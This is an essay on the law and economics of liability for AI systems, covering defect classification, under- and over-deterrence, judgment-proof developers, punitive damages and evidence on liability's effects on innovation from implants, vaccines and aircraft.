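Someone hit by a stone from a lawnmower can propose a shield over the blades and tell the jury what it would cost. It is harder to point to a specific fix for an AI model that charges a customer twice, because its developer didn't write a rule that led to the double charge. Training adjusts an enormous number of numerical weights until the model does well on examples, and nobody can readily say which weights caused a particular mistake. Dickinson imagines an autonomous truck whose neural network mistakes stopped cars for background scenery, so the truck speeds up into a traffic jam without any engineer having decided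 that it should.

Courts will more naturally treat such a failure as a design defect, because the software that fails is identical to the software that succeeds. The victim will then need to point to an alternative design. But the classification isn't obvious. A victim could compare each completed task to a bottle from the factory and argue that the one task in 1,000 that goes wrong is like a cracked bottle, a manufacturing defect for which the developer is strictly liable.

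Safeguards around the model are the easiest alternatives to prove. Suppose requiring a person to approve refunds above $500 would cost $200,000 a year and prevent 1,000 failures that would together cause $1 million in losses. A jury can understand that comparison without knowing how the model works.

The victim would find it much harder to propose different training. She might say that the developer should have trained the model on more requests in languages other than English. But retraining can change a model's behavior on other tasks, so a version that handles her request correctly may fail on someone else's. To win, she would have to show that the new version does less harm overall, which means training it and running it on a large sample of tasks, and the developer has the data, the computers and the test results. If only proposals for safeguards win in court, developers will have good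 reason to add safeguards but little reason to improve training, even where better training would prevent more harm per dollar.

A rival's model might serve as the alternative, and an expert could run both models on the same tasks. But the rival's model may be better at refunds and worse at bookings, or cost three times as much to run. A later model from the same developer is weaker evidence, because it may not have been feasible when the developer sold the old one.

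Courts could also judge an AI system without examining its inner workings. Dickinson describes a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis to compare the system's performance with that of both people and other algorithms. In the running example, a comparison with people alone would be too lax, because the agent, at 99.8%, already outperforms the staff. Comparing it with other agents would help if one had reached 99.9%, but not if the whole industry had stopped at 99.8%.

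Juries may also react more strongly to unfamiliar mistakes. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* points out that new products may be safer than old ones but pose new kinds of risk, and that a bias against such risks would discourage innovation. Juries could have this bias against an AI agent that fails less often than employees do, but in ways no employee would.

### Whether product liability adds anything

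Polinsky and Shavell question whether product liability is worth having for widely sold products. They argue that it should be credited only with the safety it adds beyond what markets and regulators already achieve. Sales can fall sharply when customers think a product is dangerous. After seven people died from contaminated Tylenol capsules in 1982, the painkiller's market share fell from 35% to 5%. Audi's sales dropped by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated on their own, although a US study later attributed the acceleration to driver error. Cars, drugs and aircraft must also meet federal safety rules.

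They back this up with studies of industries where lawsuits surged. Liability costs for makers of small aircraft rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, but the rate of fatal accidents, which had been falling for years, fell more slowly afterwards. Makers of the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus faced about two lawsuits a year in the late 1970s and 217 a year in the mid-1980s. The vaccine stayed the same, but its price rose twentyfold and over a million fewer preschool children received it. John Graham found no detectable effect of liability on car deaths between 1950 and 1988. His case studies suggested that carmakers responded mainly to their reputations and to regulators, though lawsuits may have hastened some improvements.

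Legal costs also weaken the argument that liability corrects prices. Polinsky and Shavell estimate that it takes about a dollar of legal costs to deliver a dollar to a victim. If customers bear the agent's $1 of expected harm per task themselves and underestimate it by half, they act as if each task were 50 cents cheaper than it really is. With liability, the developer adds its legal costs to the price, about 33 cents a task on Polinsky and Shavell's assumptions. Customers expect to spend another 17 cents on their own lawyers, half the true figure, because they underestimate how often they will sue. Each task now seems 50 cents too expensive, so the error is as large as it was without liability. Liability reduces the error only if customers underestimate the risk by more than half or overestimate it by more than 100%.

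Goldberg and Zipursky, who teach law at Harvard and Fordham, reply that this evidence is far too thin to justify abolishing a body of law, and that hardly any body of law could pass such a test. They add that Polinsky and Shavell's argument counts against customers' ordinary negligence suits as well as the newer defect claims. Accepting it would therefore leave customers with fewer rights than they had under an English decision of 1842, which let only direct buyers sue a careless seller. Goldberg and Zipursky's main objection is that Polinsky and Shavell leave out the principle that someone whom a seller has wrongfully injured should be able to hold it accountable. Polinsky and Shavell say that they set fairness aside, as economists usually do.

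The evidence favors Goldberg and Zipursky's position. The aircraft study compares 1950–1969, before strict liability, with 1970–1989. Victims could already sue for negligence in the earlier period, so the study measures what stricter liability added and doesn't show what would happen if nobody could sue. Other causes of accidents also changed over those decades, as Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge.

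Their argument about costs is harder to answer. They accept that markets work badly when losses are small, rare, hard to trace, delayed or hidden, and several of these describe the agent's failures. A person who gives it 100 tasks a year would meet a failure about once every ten years at 99.9% reliability and once every five years at 99.8%, so she would never learn the difference from experience. A business that submits 100,000 tasks would see 100 failures or 200, and could switch to a better agent if it kept count. The market may therefore push developers that sell to large businesses to be more reliable, at least for the failures those businesses notice and care about. Regulation makes up for weak market pressure less than it does for drugs, because a refund agent doesn't go through anything like clinical trials before it is sold.

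Lawsuits won't necessarily work where market pressure is weak, though. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the ignorance that keeps buyers from rewarding a precaution may also keep a court from recognizing its value. And a customer who doesn't notice that the agent's refund is $30 short won't sue in the first place. Lawsuits can help by publicizing problems, but only after someone has found them.

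Even Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, who can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. A cyclist hit by a self-driving car is one of those strangers, and she will also know that she is hurt and usually which car hit her.

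## Why a developer may expect to pay for too little of the harm

Strict liability leads a developer to the best level of reliability only if the developer expects to pay for all the harm its failures cause. It will often expect to pay less, because some victims never find out what happened, and many who do can't prove their claim or afford to bring it. The payment ratio, s, is what the developer expects to pay for its failures divided by the harm those failures cause, so a developer with a ratio of 1 expects to pay for exactly the harm it causes.

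### What a low payment ratio does to reliability

Under strict liability, a developer that expects to pay for a share s of the harm makes the same calculation as a developer that nobody can sue but whose buyers take a share s of the harm into account. In the running example, it therefore chooses a failure rate of p = 0.001/√s. Suppose half of the victims sue, half of those win, and courts award the winners their full loss. Then s is 0.25, and the developer chooses a failure rate of 0.002, or 99.8% reliability. It spends $5 million on prevention and pays for $5 million of the $20 million in harm. Society's total cost is $25 million, which is $5 million more than at 99.9% reliability.

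| Payment ratio | Reliability chosen | Developer's own cost | Society's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | $20 million | $20 million |
| 0.5 | 99.86% | $14.1 million | $21.2 million |
| 0.25 | 99.8% | $10 million | $25 million |
| 0.1 | 99.68% | $6.3 million | $34.8 million |
| 0.01 | 99% | $2 million | $101 million |

A ratio of 0.5 causes little loss, but the loss grows quickly below about 0.25. This result doesn't depend much on the cost curve. If halving failures takes four times the spending instead of twice, a ratio of 0.25 still leads to 99.8% reliability and costs society $3.6 million a year.

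A negligence rule can work even when developers expect to pay for a smaller share of the harm, because a developer that meets the standard owes nothing. Suppose the standard is 99.9%, which costs $10 million a year to meet, and a careless developer is liable for all its failures. If the developer expects to pay for half the harm, carelessness costs it at least $14.1 million a year, so it complies. It stops complying only when that share drops below a quarter.

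This advantage disappears if courts charge a careless developer only for the failures that proper care would have prevented. At a ratio of 0.25, the developer could then lower reliability to 99.8%, spend $5 million on prevention and pay a quarter of the extra $10 million in harm, for a total of $7.5 million instead of $10 million to meet the standard. Under this rule, any ratio below 1 leads the developer to fall short of the standard.

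### Failures that nobody traces to the AI

A customer whose card is wrongly charged by a business's AI system will probably complain to the business. If the business refunds her and blames a clerk, the developer never hears of the error. Crimes are even harder to trace to a developer. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, someone whose bank login was stolen with the help of AI may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which developer made it.

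How a developer releases a model also affects how easily victims can trace harm to it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep records of what users did. If it publishes the model's weights, anyone can run a private copy, and Ramakrishnan notes that victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to show which model the attacker used. Suppose a model would do $10 million of harm if the developer kept it on its servers, with a payment ratio of 0.5, and $30 million if the developer published the weights, with a ratio of 0.1. Publishing would triple the harm but reduce the developer's expected payments from $5 million to $3 million. Under negligence, the developer must also consider that a jury may find the riskier release unreasonable.

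Developers can also lower the ratio by not looking for failures. Ramakrishnan compares AI companies to makers of toxic substances, whose safety tests can give plaintiffs evidence that the product causes harm and that the company knew it. In the running example, a developer that cut its ratio from 0.5 to 0.25 by dropping a monitoring program would save $4.1 million a year in prevention and damages, while society's costs would rise by $3.8 million.

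### Proving that the developer caused the harm

Even if a victim knows which system hurt her, under negligence the developer pays only if it skipped a well-established precaution and she can show that the precaution would have prevented her injury, as the law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?*. Suppose a developer skips a round of safety tests and its chatbot then gives someone advice that injures him. He must show that skipping the tests was careless, that the tests would have revealed this fault, and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. An engineer can't settle this by tracing the bad advice through the model's weights.

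Ramakrishnan thinks courts can deal with much of this. They already judge carmakers by crash rates and by what managers knew when they approved a design, and a plaintiff can prove that someone drove badly without explaining how the driver's brain works. Courts also relax the rules on causation when the ordinary rules would defeat the claims of a whole class of deserving victims, as they did for people with cancers caused by asbestos. If a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. Calabresi, by then a federal judge, went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), writing that if an act is careless because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it.

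These rules mainly help victims who already have good evidence of carelessness. Getting that evidence usually means hiring experts and reading the developer's internal records. A family may do this after a death, but a customer won't over a $1,000 error. Ramakrishnan accepts that the expense lowers the value of settlements and may stop some people from suing, even when a model has behaved so badly that the developer was almost certainly careless.

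Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about which decisions courts will examine. Weil says that when the driver of a large SUV hits someone, the court asks whether he was speeding or texting, not whether he needed such a large vehicle. By the same logic, if OpenAI did all the standard testing and a criminal then tricked its model into running an enormous internet scam, OpenAI would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Ramakrishnan replies that a company can be careless just by releasing a product, as a Pennsylvania court held about drugs too harmful for anyone to use. In the lawsuits he found, AI developers argued that they had taken reasonable precautions, not that nobody could have predicted or prevented their models' behavior.

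Those arguments are weaker evidence than verdicts would be, because they show only what defense lawyers expect to persuade a jury. If Weil is right, a developer pays for none of the harm from failures that no established precaution would have stopped. Lawsuits would then give the developer no reason to wait until better safeguards exist.

### Legal costs, small losses and delay

A victim with a $1,000 loss will not spend $20,000 on lawyers and experts to recover it, even if her case is strong. Many lawyers work for a share of the award, but a third of $1,000 would not cover the cost of a lawsuit.

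In the running example, the 10,000 victims at 99.9% reliability have lost $10 million in total, which would be worth suing over if they could sue together. Polinsky and Shavell noted in 2010 that class actions over defective products had become harder to bring, although victims could combine their cases in other ways. Combining claims is harder if the victims live in different states or countries, and a contract may forbid customers to sue as a group.

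The developer's own legal fees have the opposite effect, because they make each lawsuit more expensive for it. If it pays damages for a quarter of the harm, plus Polinsky and Shavell's figure of 33 cents in legal costs per dollar of damages, its payment ratio is about 0.33, and it chooses 99.83% reliability instead of 99.8%. It also pays to defend the lawsuits it wins. For small losses, though, the victims' legal costs matter more, because they can deter victims from suing, and the developer has no legal fees if nobody sues.

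Delay also reduces what the developer expects to pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that several years, or even decades, can pass between the filing of a claim and the final judgment. If a company discounts future payments at 10% a year, a $1,000 payment five years from now costs it $621 in today's money, unless the court adds interest.

### Harm that gives nobody a claim

Most of the running example's failures cause purely financial losses, which tort law rarely covers. If a careless developer releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer probably has no claim against the developer under current negligence law, though she would have one against a human salesman who did the same thing. Ramakrishnan calls this gap a "remedial black hole". It also exists for severe emotional distress, such as that of a child after sexualized conversations with a chatbot. Ramakrishnan wants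 courts to close the gap by requiring developers to take care that their systems don't do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

Suppose nine tenths of the agent's harm is purely financial and the developer pays only for the rest, in full. Its payment ratio is then 0.1, so it chooses 99.68% reliability and society's costs reach $34.8 million. Contracts could raise the ratio by letting the businesses recover their own losses from the developer, but the businesses' customers usually have no contract with the developer.

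Some harm falls on the public as a whole. Both Weil and van der Merwe et al. give the example of AI that interferes in an election, over which no individual voter could bring a tort suit. A developer that faced only lawsuits would expect to pay nothing for this harm.

### How often injured people claim

According to the legal review site Jotwell, James Anderson and colleagues at RAND surveyed more than 17,000 American adults and found about 3,000 who had suffered a significant injury or illness in 2017. About 26% of them thought somebody else was to blame, 7% sought compensation from whoever they blamed, and 2% sued. Lawyers turned away 53% of the people who approached them, more than double the share in a RAND study thirty years earlier. They usually did so because a lawsuit would cost too much for its chance of success.

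The 2% figure is not a payment ratio, because many of those people fell ill through nobody's fault and the survey couldn't establish who had a valid claim. Among people who blamed somebody, about 27% sought compensation and 8% sued, but some of those who blamed somebody may have been wrong about who was responsible. Defendants also settle some claims before anyone sues.

Whether victims claim depends heavily on how bad the injury is. Among people who blamed somebody for an extremely serious injury or illness, 93% sought compensation. The payment ratio is measured in dollars, so it can be much higher than the share of victims who claim. Suppose 1% of the agent's failures cause $50,000 of harm each and the rest cause about $505 each. If 93% of victims in the first group and 5% in the second recover in full, only 6% of all victims receive anything, but the developer pays for 49% of the harm.

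The 49% average is misleading if the developer can work on the two kinds of failure separately. The developer would then reduce serious failures almost to the best rate for society but let small ones happen about four and a half times as often as is best.

The share of harm a developer pays for also depends on the kind of accident. *Accidental Injury Compensation in the United States* (Hensler, Marquis and colleagues, 1991) found that only 19% of injured people considered a liability claim, but that victims of motor accidents used the tort system more than others. They were more likely to be badly hurt and to blame someone else. A company whose self-driving car hits a cyclist should therefore expect to pay for a larger share of the harm than one whose AI agent miscalculates refunds.

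### Harm larger than the developer's assets

A developer is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages. The economic analysis of this problem comes largely from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986). Someone with $30,000 who causes a $100,000 accident loses the same amount as if the accident had cost $30,000, so the other $70,000 doesn't affect how careful she is. Shavell applies the same reasoning to an electric company with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

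Suppose an AI company worth $100 billion runs a system that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss, perhaps by helping someone attack power grids. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. The company can lose at most $100 billion, so even if every victim sues and wins, it expects to pay only $100 million a year, a payment ratio of 0.1. A safeguard that halved the chance of the attack for $80 million a year would reduce expected harm by $500 million but the company's expected payments by only $50 million, so under strict liability the company would reject it.

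Under negligence, the company might adopt the safeguard. If the court's standard requires it, adopting it removes the whole $100 million in expected payments, which justifies spending $80 million. Shavell proves more generally that under strict liability, injurers with few assets take no care, and care rises gradually as their assets grow. He also proves that under negligence, they switch to full care once their assets reach some level below the harm they could cause. If the safeguard cost $200 million a year, the company would need to be worth $200 billion to adopt it under negligence and $400 billion under strict liability.

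This advantage also depends on victims being able to prove that the safeguard would have stopped the attack. If they could prove it only half the time, a company that left out the safeguard would expect to pay $50 million, so it would not spend $80 million to add it.

Limited assets also weaken the incentive to make a disaster smaller. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but the more profitable release would do $5 trillion of damage instead of $1 trillion. Under strict liability the developer picks the more profitable release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful. This is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring negligence, although negligence requires juries to judge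 precautions against disasters that have never happened before. The developer may not even lose everything, since judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harm because they think such liability is unfair.

Small developers have the same problem with ordinary failures. Suppose a start-up with $3 million sells the running example's agent. At 99.9% reliability, it would owe $10 million a year in damages, more than three times what it has. It would have to spend $33 million to reach 99.97% reliability and get its damages below $3 million. Strict liability therefore gives it little reason to spend anything beyond what its buyers demand.

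Voluntary insurance doesn't solve the problem, because a company whose assets are small relative to the harm it could cause has little reason to buy it. If the $100 billion company insured itself for the full $1 trillion, nine tenths of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Governments can make insurance compulsory, and Shavell (2005) examines this remedy in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

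### Multiplying damages

Economists used to treat injurers who escape detection and injurers who can't pay as much the same problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate them. The distinction matters because courts can make up for missed cases by awarding more in the cases that reach them:

damages = harm ÷ probability that the developer has to pay

If a failure costs $1,000 and the developer pays for one failure in four, the award should be $4,000, with $1,000 in compensation and $3,000 in punitive damages. The developer then expects to pay $1,000 per failure and chooses 99.9% reliability. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

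When setting punitive damages, current law emphasizes the defendant's wealth and how reprehensible its conduct was. The law professor Calandrillo (2012) objects that deterrence can require punitive damages even when the conduct wasn't outrageous, and that huge awards based only on moral offense can deter too much. On this view, a developer whose agent quietly shortchanges thousands of customers should pay several times the harm in the few cases that come to light, while a carmaker whose car hits a cyclist in front of witnesses should usually pay only for the harm itself, even if the jury is angry.

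A court has to estimate the probability that the developer will pay, but the estimate doesn't need to be very accurate. If the court in the example thinks the developer pays half the time, it awards $2,000, and society's total cost is $21.2 million. If it thinks the developer pays a tenth of the time, it awards $10,000, the developer raises reliability to 99.94%, which is higher than the best level, and the total is $22.1 million. Both totals are lower than the $25 million that results when the court uses no multiplier.

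Larger awards also attract more lawsuits. If $4,000 awards led 80% of victims to sue instead of half, and half of those who sued still won, the developer would expect to pay $1,600 per failure. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Yun adds that publicity about punitive awards can change how uncompensated victims behave, and calculates that this lowers the right multiplier.

Multiplying damages can't help where the probability of payment is zero, as with election interference or a financial loss that gives the victim no claim. It also doesn't help once damages exceed the company's assets. If the $100 billion company had an even chance of escaping liability for its $1 trillion disaster, the formula would set damages at $2 trillion. The company could still lose at most $100 billion, so its expected payment would be $50 million a year whether the court awarded $1 trillion or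 $2 trillion. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe, while the company can still pay.

### Lost customers and reputation

A developer that escapes damages may still lose business. Ramakrishnan quotes a summary of several empirical studies, in which the threat of a lawsuit to a company's reputation deterred it more than the money it might have to pay. If each dollar of harm in the running example cost the developer 25 cents in damages and another 25 cents in lost profit, it would behave as if its payment ratio were 0.5. It would choose 99.86% reliability, and the loss to society would shrink from $5 million a year to $1.2 million.

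Reputation can thus make up for much of a moderate shortfall, but mainly for failures that customers notice and trace to the developer.

The prospect of losing customers also adds nothing to the company's incentive to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it. The company's $100 billion value already consists largely of the profits investors expect from future customers, so losing those customers is part of losing the $100 billion.

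## Why a developer may expect to pay too much

The payment ratio can also rise above 1. In the previous section, a $4,000 award for a $1,000 loss was right because the developer paid for only one failure in four. If every victim sues and wins, the same award gives a payment ratio of 4. The developer then chooses a failure rate of 0.001/√4 = 0.0005, or 99.95% reliability. It spends $20 million a year on prevention and leaves $5 million of harm, for a total cost to society of $25 million. That is $5 million more than at 99.9% reliability, the same extra cost as at a ratio of 0.25.

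The developer also passes the damages on to the businesses that use the agent, so a high ratio makes the agent more expensive as well as more reliable.

| Payment ratio | Reliability chosen | Expected harm per task | Damages in the price of a task | Society's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | $1.00 | $1.00 | $20 million |
| 2 | 99.93% | $0.71 | $1.41 | $21.2 million |
| 4 | 99.95% | $0.50 | $2.00 | $25 million |
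| 10 | 99.97% | $0.32 | $3.16 | $34.8 million |

The last column leaves out the tasks that businesses don't submit because of the higher price. At a ratio of 4, a business won't submit a task worth $1 more than its running cost, although society would gain 50 cents from it. If halving failures takes four times the spending instead of twice, society also loses more from overpayment than from underpayment, with losses of $4.9 million a year at a ratio of 4 and $3.6 million at a ratio of 0.25.

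Large awards matter less under negligence, because a developer that meets a correct standard of 99.9% owes nothing. But if the standard is excessive, large awards can lead the developer to comply when it would otherwise ignore the standard. At a ratio of 1, the developer complies with any standard below 99.95%. At a ratio of 4, ignoring the standard costs it at least $40 million a year, so it complies with any standard below 99.975%.

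### Overspending on reliability and supplying less

A developer that expects to pay too much can test its system for longer than is worthwhile or add too many checks. It can also supply less by releasing the system late, raising the price, removing a feature, making the system refuse certain requests, or leaving the market.

The developer's choice of reliability depends largely on whether better reliability would reduce what it pays in lawsuits. If awards are four times too high and each prevented failure saves one award, the developer overspends on prevention. If it expects lawsuits to cost $5 million a year however well the agent works, extra testing won't reduce that cost. Its best target is still 99.9%, but it will stop selling the agent if the agent earns less than $5 million a year before lawsuit costs.

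Refusals can look like better reliability. In the second section's example, the agent failed on 0.05% of requests in English and 0.55% of requests in other languages. If it refused every non-English request, its reliability would rise from 99.9% to 99.95%, even though it handled English requests no better. A million requests a year would go back to human staff or go unanswered.

### Punitive damages that exceed the missed claims

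A carmaker that pays for 90% of serious crashes needs to pay only about 1.1 times the harm in each of those cases to make up for the crashes it doesn't pay for. If juries instead add $3 of punitive damages to each dollar of compensation, its payment ratio is 3.6.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi, writing for the Cato Institute, counted 100 American punitive awards of at least $100 million by 2008. The largest was $145 billion, in a class action against cigarette makers. He found that such awards bore little relation to any principle of deterrence. Since 2003 the US Supreme Court has suggested keeping punitive damages below ten times compensation. Even within that limit, a developer whose victims all recover could pay almost 11 times the harm it caused, because it owes the compensation as well.

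Viscusi thinks awards this unpredictable cannot guide a company's design choices. He compared states that allow punitive damages with states that don't, and found no significant difference in accidental deaths, chemical spills or insurance premiums. If he is right, punitive damages mainly reduce supply and do little to raise reliability. But the comparison could miss an effect on products sold nationally, because a carmaker that fears punitive damages in one state will usually change the car it sells in all of them.

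### Judging a design after the accident

A developer chooses its checks before anyone is hurt, but a jury judges that choice after someone has been. Suppose an extra check would cost 2 cents a task and prevent 100 failures a year across 10 million tasks, and each failure costs a customer $1,000. The check would save customers an average of 1 cent a task, so the developer is right to leave it out. At trial, the jury meets a customer who lost $1,000 and learns that a 2-cent check would have prevented the loss. Judge Frank Easterbrook described this problem in a case about a department store escalator, writing that the injured passenger appears as "a person, not a probability", while the people whom the existing design protects are invisible.

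Viscusi tested this hindsight bias with a decision about a railroad. Mock jurors favored taking the risk when he asked them before any accident. When he told others that an accident had followed, they found the same decision reckless and awarded punitive damages. Judges were more consistent, but they showed a bias against new products. Viscusi asked state judges to choose between an old drug with a known 1-in-100,000 risk of death and a new one whose risk was probably 1 in 150,000 but could be as high as 1 in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on average, 57% chose the old one, explaining that a company gets less blame for a familiar danger.

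Juries can also make a company pay more because it compared costs and benefits. Chrysler calculated that a stronger minivan door latch would cost $100,000 in retooling plus 50 cents a vehicle, and decided against it. A jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages after the plaintiff's lawyers presented the calculation as cold-blooded. In an experiment, mock jurors punished a company for such an analysis even when the analysis followed the federal car safety agency's method and valued a life as highly as the agency did. A developer that wrote down the running example's arithmetic would risk the same treatment. If it responds by not analyzing its failures at all, it may end up with too little reliability as easily as too much.

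Hindsight leads a developer to make its product too reliable when extra precautions would satisfy a jury, so it adds the 2-cent check and others like it. If jurors would find fault whatever the developer had done, more checks would not protect it, and it is in effect strictly liable. It then stays near the best level of reliability, provided awards match the harm, and recovers the damages through its price.

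### Benefits that nobody pays the developer for

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the $1 of harm its agent is expected to cause per task but gets no credit for avoiding the $3 expected from human staff. People who would have been harmed by a clerk's mistake don't know it, so they have no reason to pay the developer. The missing credit doesn't change the level of reliability the developer aims for, because another dollar spent on prevention still saves the same damages. But it can delay the agent's release and, as the third section explains, push businesses back to human staff.

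Suppose the agent would earn its developer $18 million a year before damages. At 99.8% reliability the developer would owe $20 million a year, so it waits twelve months, until the agent reaches 99.9% and damages fall to $10 million. During that year human staff do the work and cause $30 million of harm, $10 million more than the agent would have caused. The developer releases the agent later than is best for society, even though every victim's award would have equaled her loss.

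Reducing the awards is a poor solution, because a customer whose card the agent charged twice has lost money no matter how many other people the agent helped. Making businesses pay for their staff's honest mistakes would correct the imbalance directly. Businesses would then have a reason to pay up to $2 more per task for the agent.

The agent's other benefits can also go to people who don't pay for it. For example, resolving a certain type of complaint might be worth $4 to the business and $16 to its customer, with $5 of expected harm. Society would gain $15 on average each time the agent handled one. But the business would pay at most $4, and the developer would expect to owe $5 in damages, so the developer would have the agent refuse.

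When reliability takes up other people's time, the same gap leads to too much reliability. Suppose a message asking every customer to confirm her request takes 30 seconds and prevents 500 failures a year, which saves the developer $500,000 in damages. At $20 an hour, the 10 million delays cost customers about $1.7 million, but the developer will ignore this cost unless customers complain or leave. If they don't, it adds the message, and society is worse off by about $1.2 million a year.

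### Implants, vaccines and aircraft

Makers of medical implants lost access to materials because of lawsuits against their suppliers. Vitek made jaw implants with a polymer from DuPont. When the implants failed and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont instead. DuPont won every case, but Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, report that defending them took ten years and cost more than $40 million, while DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from these implants. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling to makers of many kinds of permanent implant.

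Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared US patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants because lawsuits had targeted those directly. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990, but implant patenting then fell by 36% relative to the rest. Patenting by US implant makers also fell relative to patenting by foreign ones, who could more easily buy polymers elsewhere, so lower demand for implants probably wasn't the main cause. DuPont's polymer research did not suffer. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the injuries that some of those devices would have caused. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that don't design or make implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

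DuPont paid no damages, so the chilling effect here came mostly from legal costs and fear of future awards. It reduced supply without making the polymer safer.

Congress had earlier limited vaccine makers' liability in a 1986 law, after the surge in lawsuits described in the third section. The law also set up a scheme that compensates injured people without requiring proof of fault. The economist Amy Finkelstein found 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines after three policy changes meant to increase vaccination, including this protection from lawsuits. The policies also made vaccines more profitable by raising demand, so her figure doesn't isolate the effect of the protection. The case for protecting vaccine makers is also unusually strong, because each vaccinated person makes infection less likely for others who pay nothing.

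Economists disagree most about small private aircraft. US manufacturers shipped 18,000 of them in 1978 and 928 in 1994. In 1987, the three main makers of single-engine planes said that liability cost them $70,000 to $100,000 per plane, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) attributes a 90% fall in sales to liability costs, and estimates that the aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000.

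These estimates probably overstate the effect of liability. Works in Progress' *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022) points out that shipments began falling sharply in 1980, several years before liability insurance became expensive. Fuel prices rose, a recession followed, and a change in tax rules made new planes less attractive than the many used ones from the 1970s. Sales of private boats also fell by 66% between 1979 and 1982. The liability cost per new plane is also misleading, because a maker with 50,000 old planes in service must insure all of them. If its sales fall from 5,000 to 500 a year, that cost rises about tenfold even if its total bill hardly changes.

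In 1994 Congress barred lawsuits against manufacturers of small planes over accidents involving planes or parts more than 18 years old. Shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000, but that was still only 16% of their 1978 level, and prices kept rising. Experts the GAO consulted rated the law as the biggest cause of the recovery in manufacturing, but also credited a strong economy and a new system for sharing ownership of business jets.

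The 18-year limit also created a natural experiment, because a plane's design doesn't change when it turns 18 but its owner loses the right to sue the manufacturer. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft and found that accidents became less likely after the cutoff. Owners flew less, especially at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) puts the drop in the probability of an accident at about 13.6%. The result shows that people take more care when nobody else will pay for their accidents. It can't show whether the threat of lawsuits had made the planes safer, because the manufacturers had settled the designs at least 18 years earlier.

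### When liability encourages safer products

Liability can also make companies invent more. In the model in *Punishing Robots*, the effort a company puts into a new product is

(b_N − b_O) + (r_O − r_N) × H

where b is the profit from the new (N) or old (O) product before liability, r is the probability that the product injures someone, and H is what an injury costs the company. A higher H encourages research on products that are safer than the old one and discourages research on riskier ones. Suppose a new version of the running example's agent would cause 10,000 fewer failures a year. Raising the expected payment from $250 to $1,000 per failure makes the new version worth $7.5 million a year more to the developer. If the new version could do more tasks but caused 10,000 more failures, the same change would make it worth $7.5 million less.

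Medical malpractice law provides some of the best evidence for the encouraging effect. Galasso and Luo studied patents from 1985 to 2005 and report for the Cato Institute that state caps on damages for pain and suffering reduced patenting of medical instruments by about 14%. The fall was largest in specialties where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopedics, and small in dentistry and optics. Patents on nonmedical measuring instruments did not fall, which suggests that the caps were the cause. Doctors who feared lawsuits had apparently been buying devices that reduced their risk. A business that is liable for its AI agent's mistakes might likewise pay more for a reliable agent or for software that checks its work.

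In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Michael Moore found that large American manufacturers with higher liability costs in the early 1980s spent more on research, except where those costs were very high. At the average for their sample, liability raised the ratio of research spending to sales by 15%. This evidence is weaker than the malpractice study, because it compares different companies over a few years. Inventive companies may also face higher insurance premiums because their products are new, and Viscusi found that industries with rapid technological change had higher liability costs. He also doubts that all the extra research was worthwhile, since customers might not have been willing to pay for the safety it produced.

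Actual lawsuits had both effects on makers of medical devices. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020. A large group of lawsuits over one type of device lasted about seven years on average. During that time, the company being sued was about 40% less likely in any given year to apply for approval of a new device of that type. Rivals making the same type of device cut back about half as much. New products returned to their earlier rate around the second year after the lawsuits ended, and the slowdown did not spread to other types of device.

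Companies did not cut back on inventing during the lawsuits, and a larger share of their patents concerned safety. The devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were involved in fewer reported deaths and injuries. The economists lacked data on how often doctors used each device, so lower use could explain part of the decline.

Galasso and Luo conclude that American product liability does not substantially discourage investment in innovation. They add that the threat of lawsuits deters companies only if lawsuits cost them something. But a seven-year delay can harm patients, and the study covers companies large enough to survive one. The jaw implant case suggests that small companies suffer more when their suppliers leave.

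### How far AI resembles these industries

An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers can correct a fault for every customer at once, so it builds up less liability for old products than an aircraft maker, which can do little about a design flaw in a plane it sold twenty years ago. The AI developer therefore has less reason to delay release until it has found every fault. A developer that publishes its model's weights loses this advantage because it can't recall the copies.

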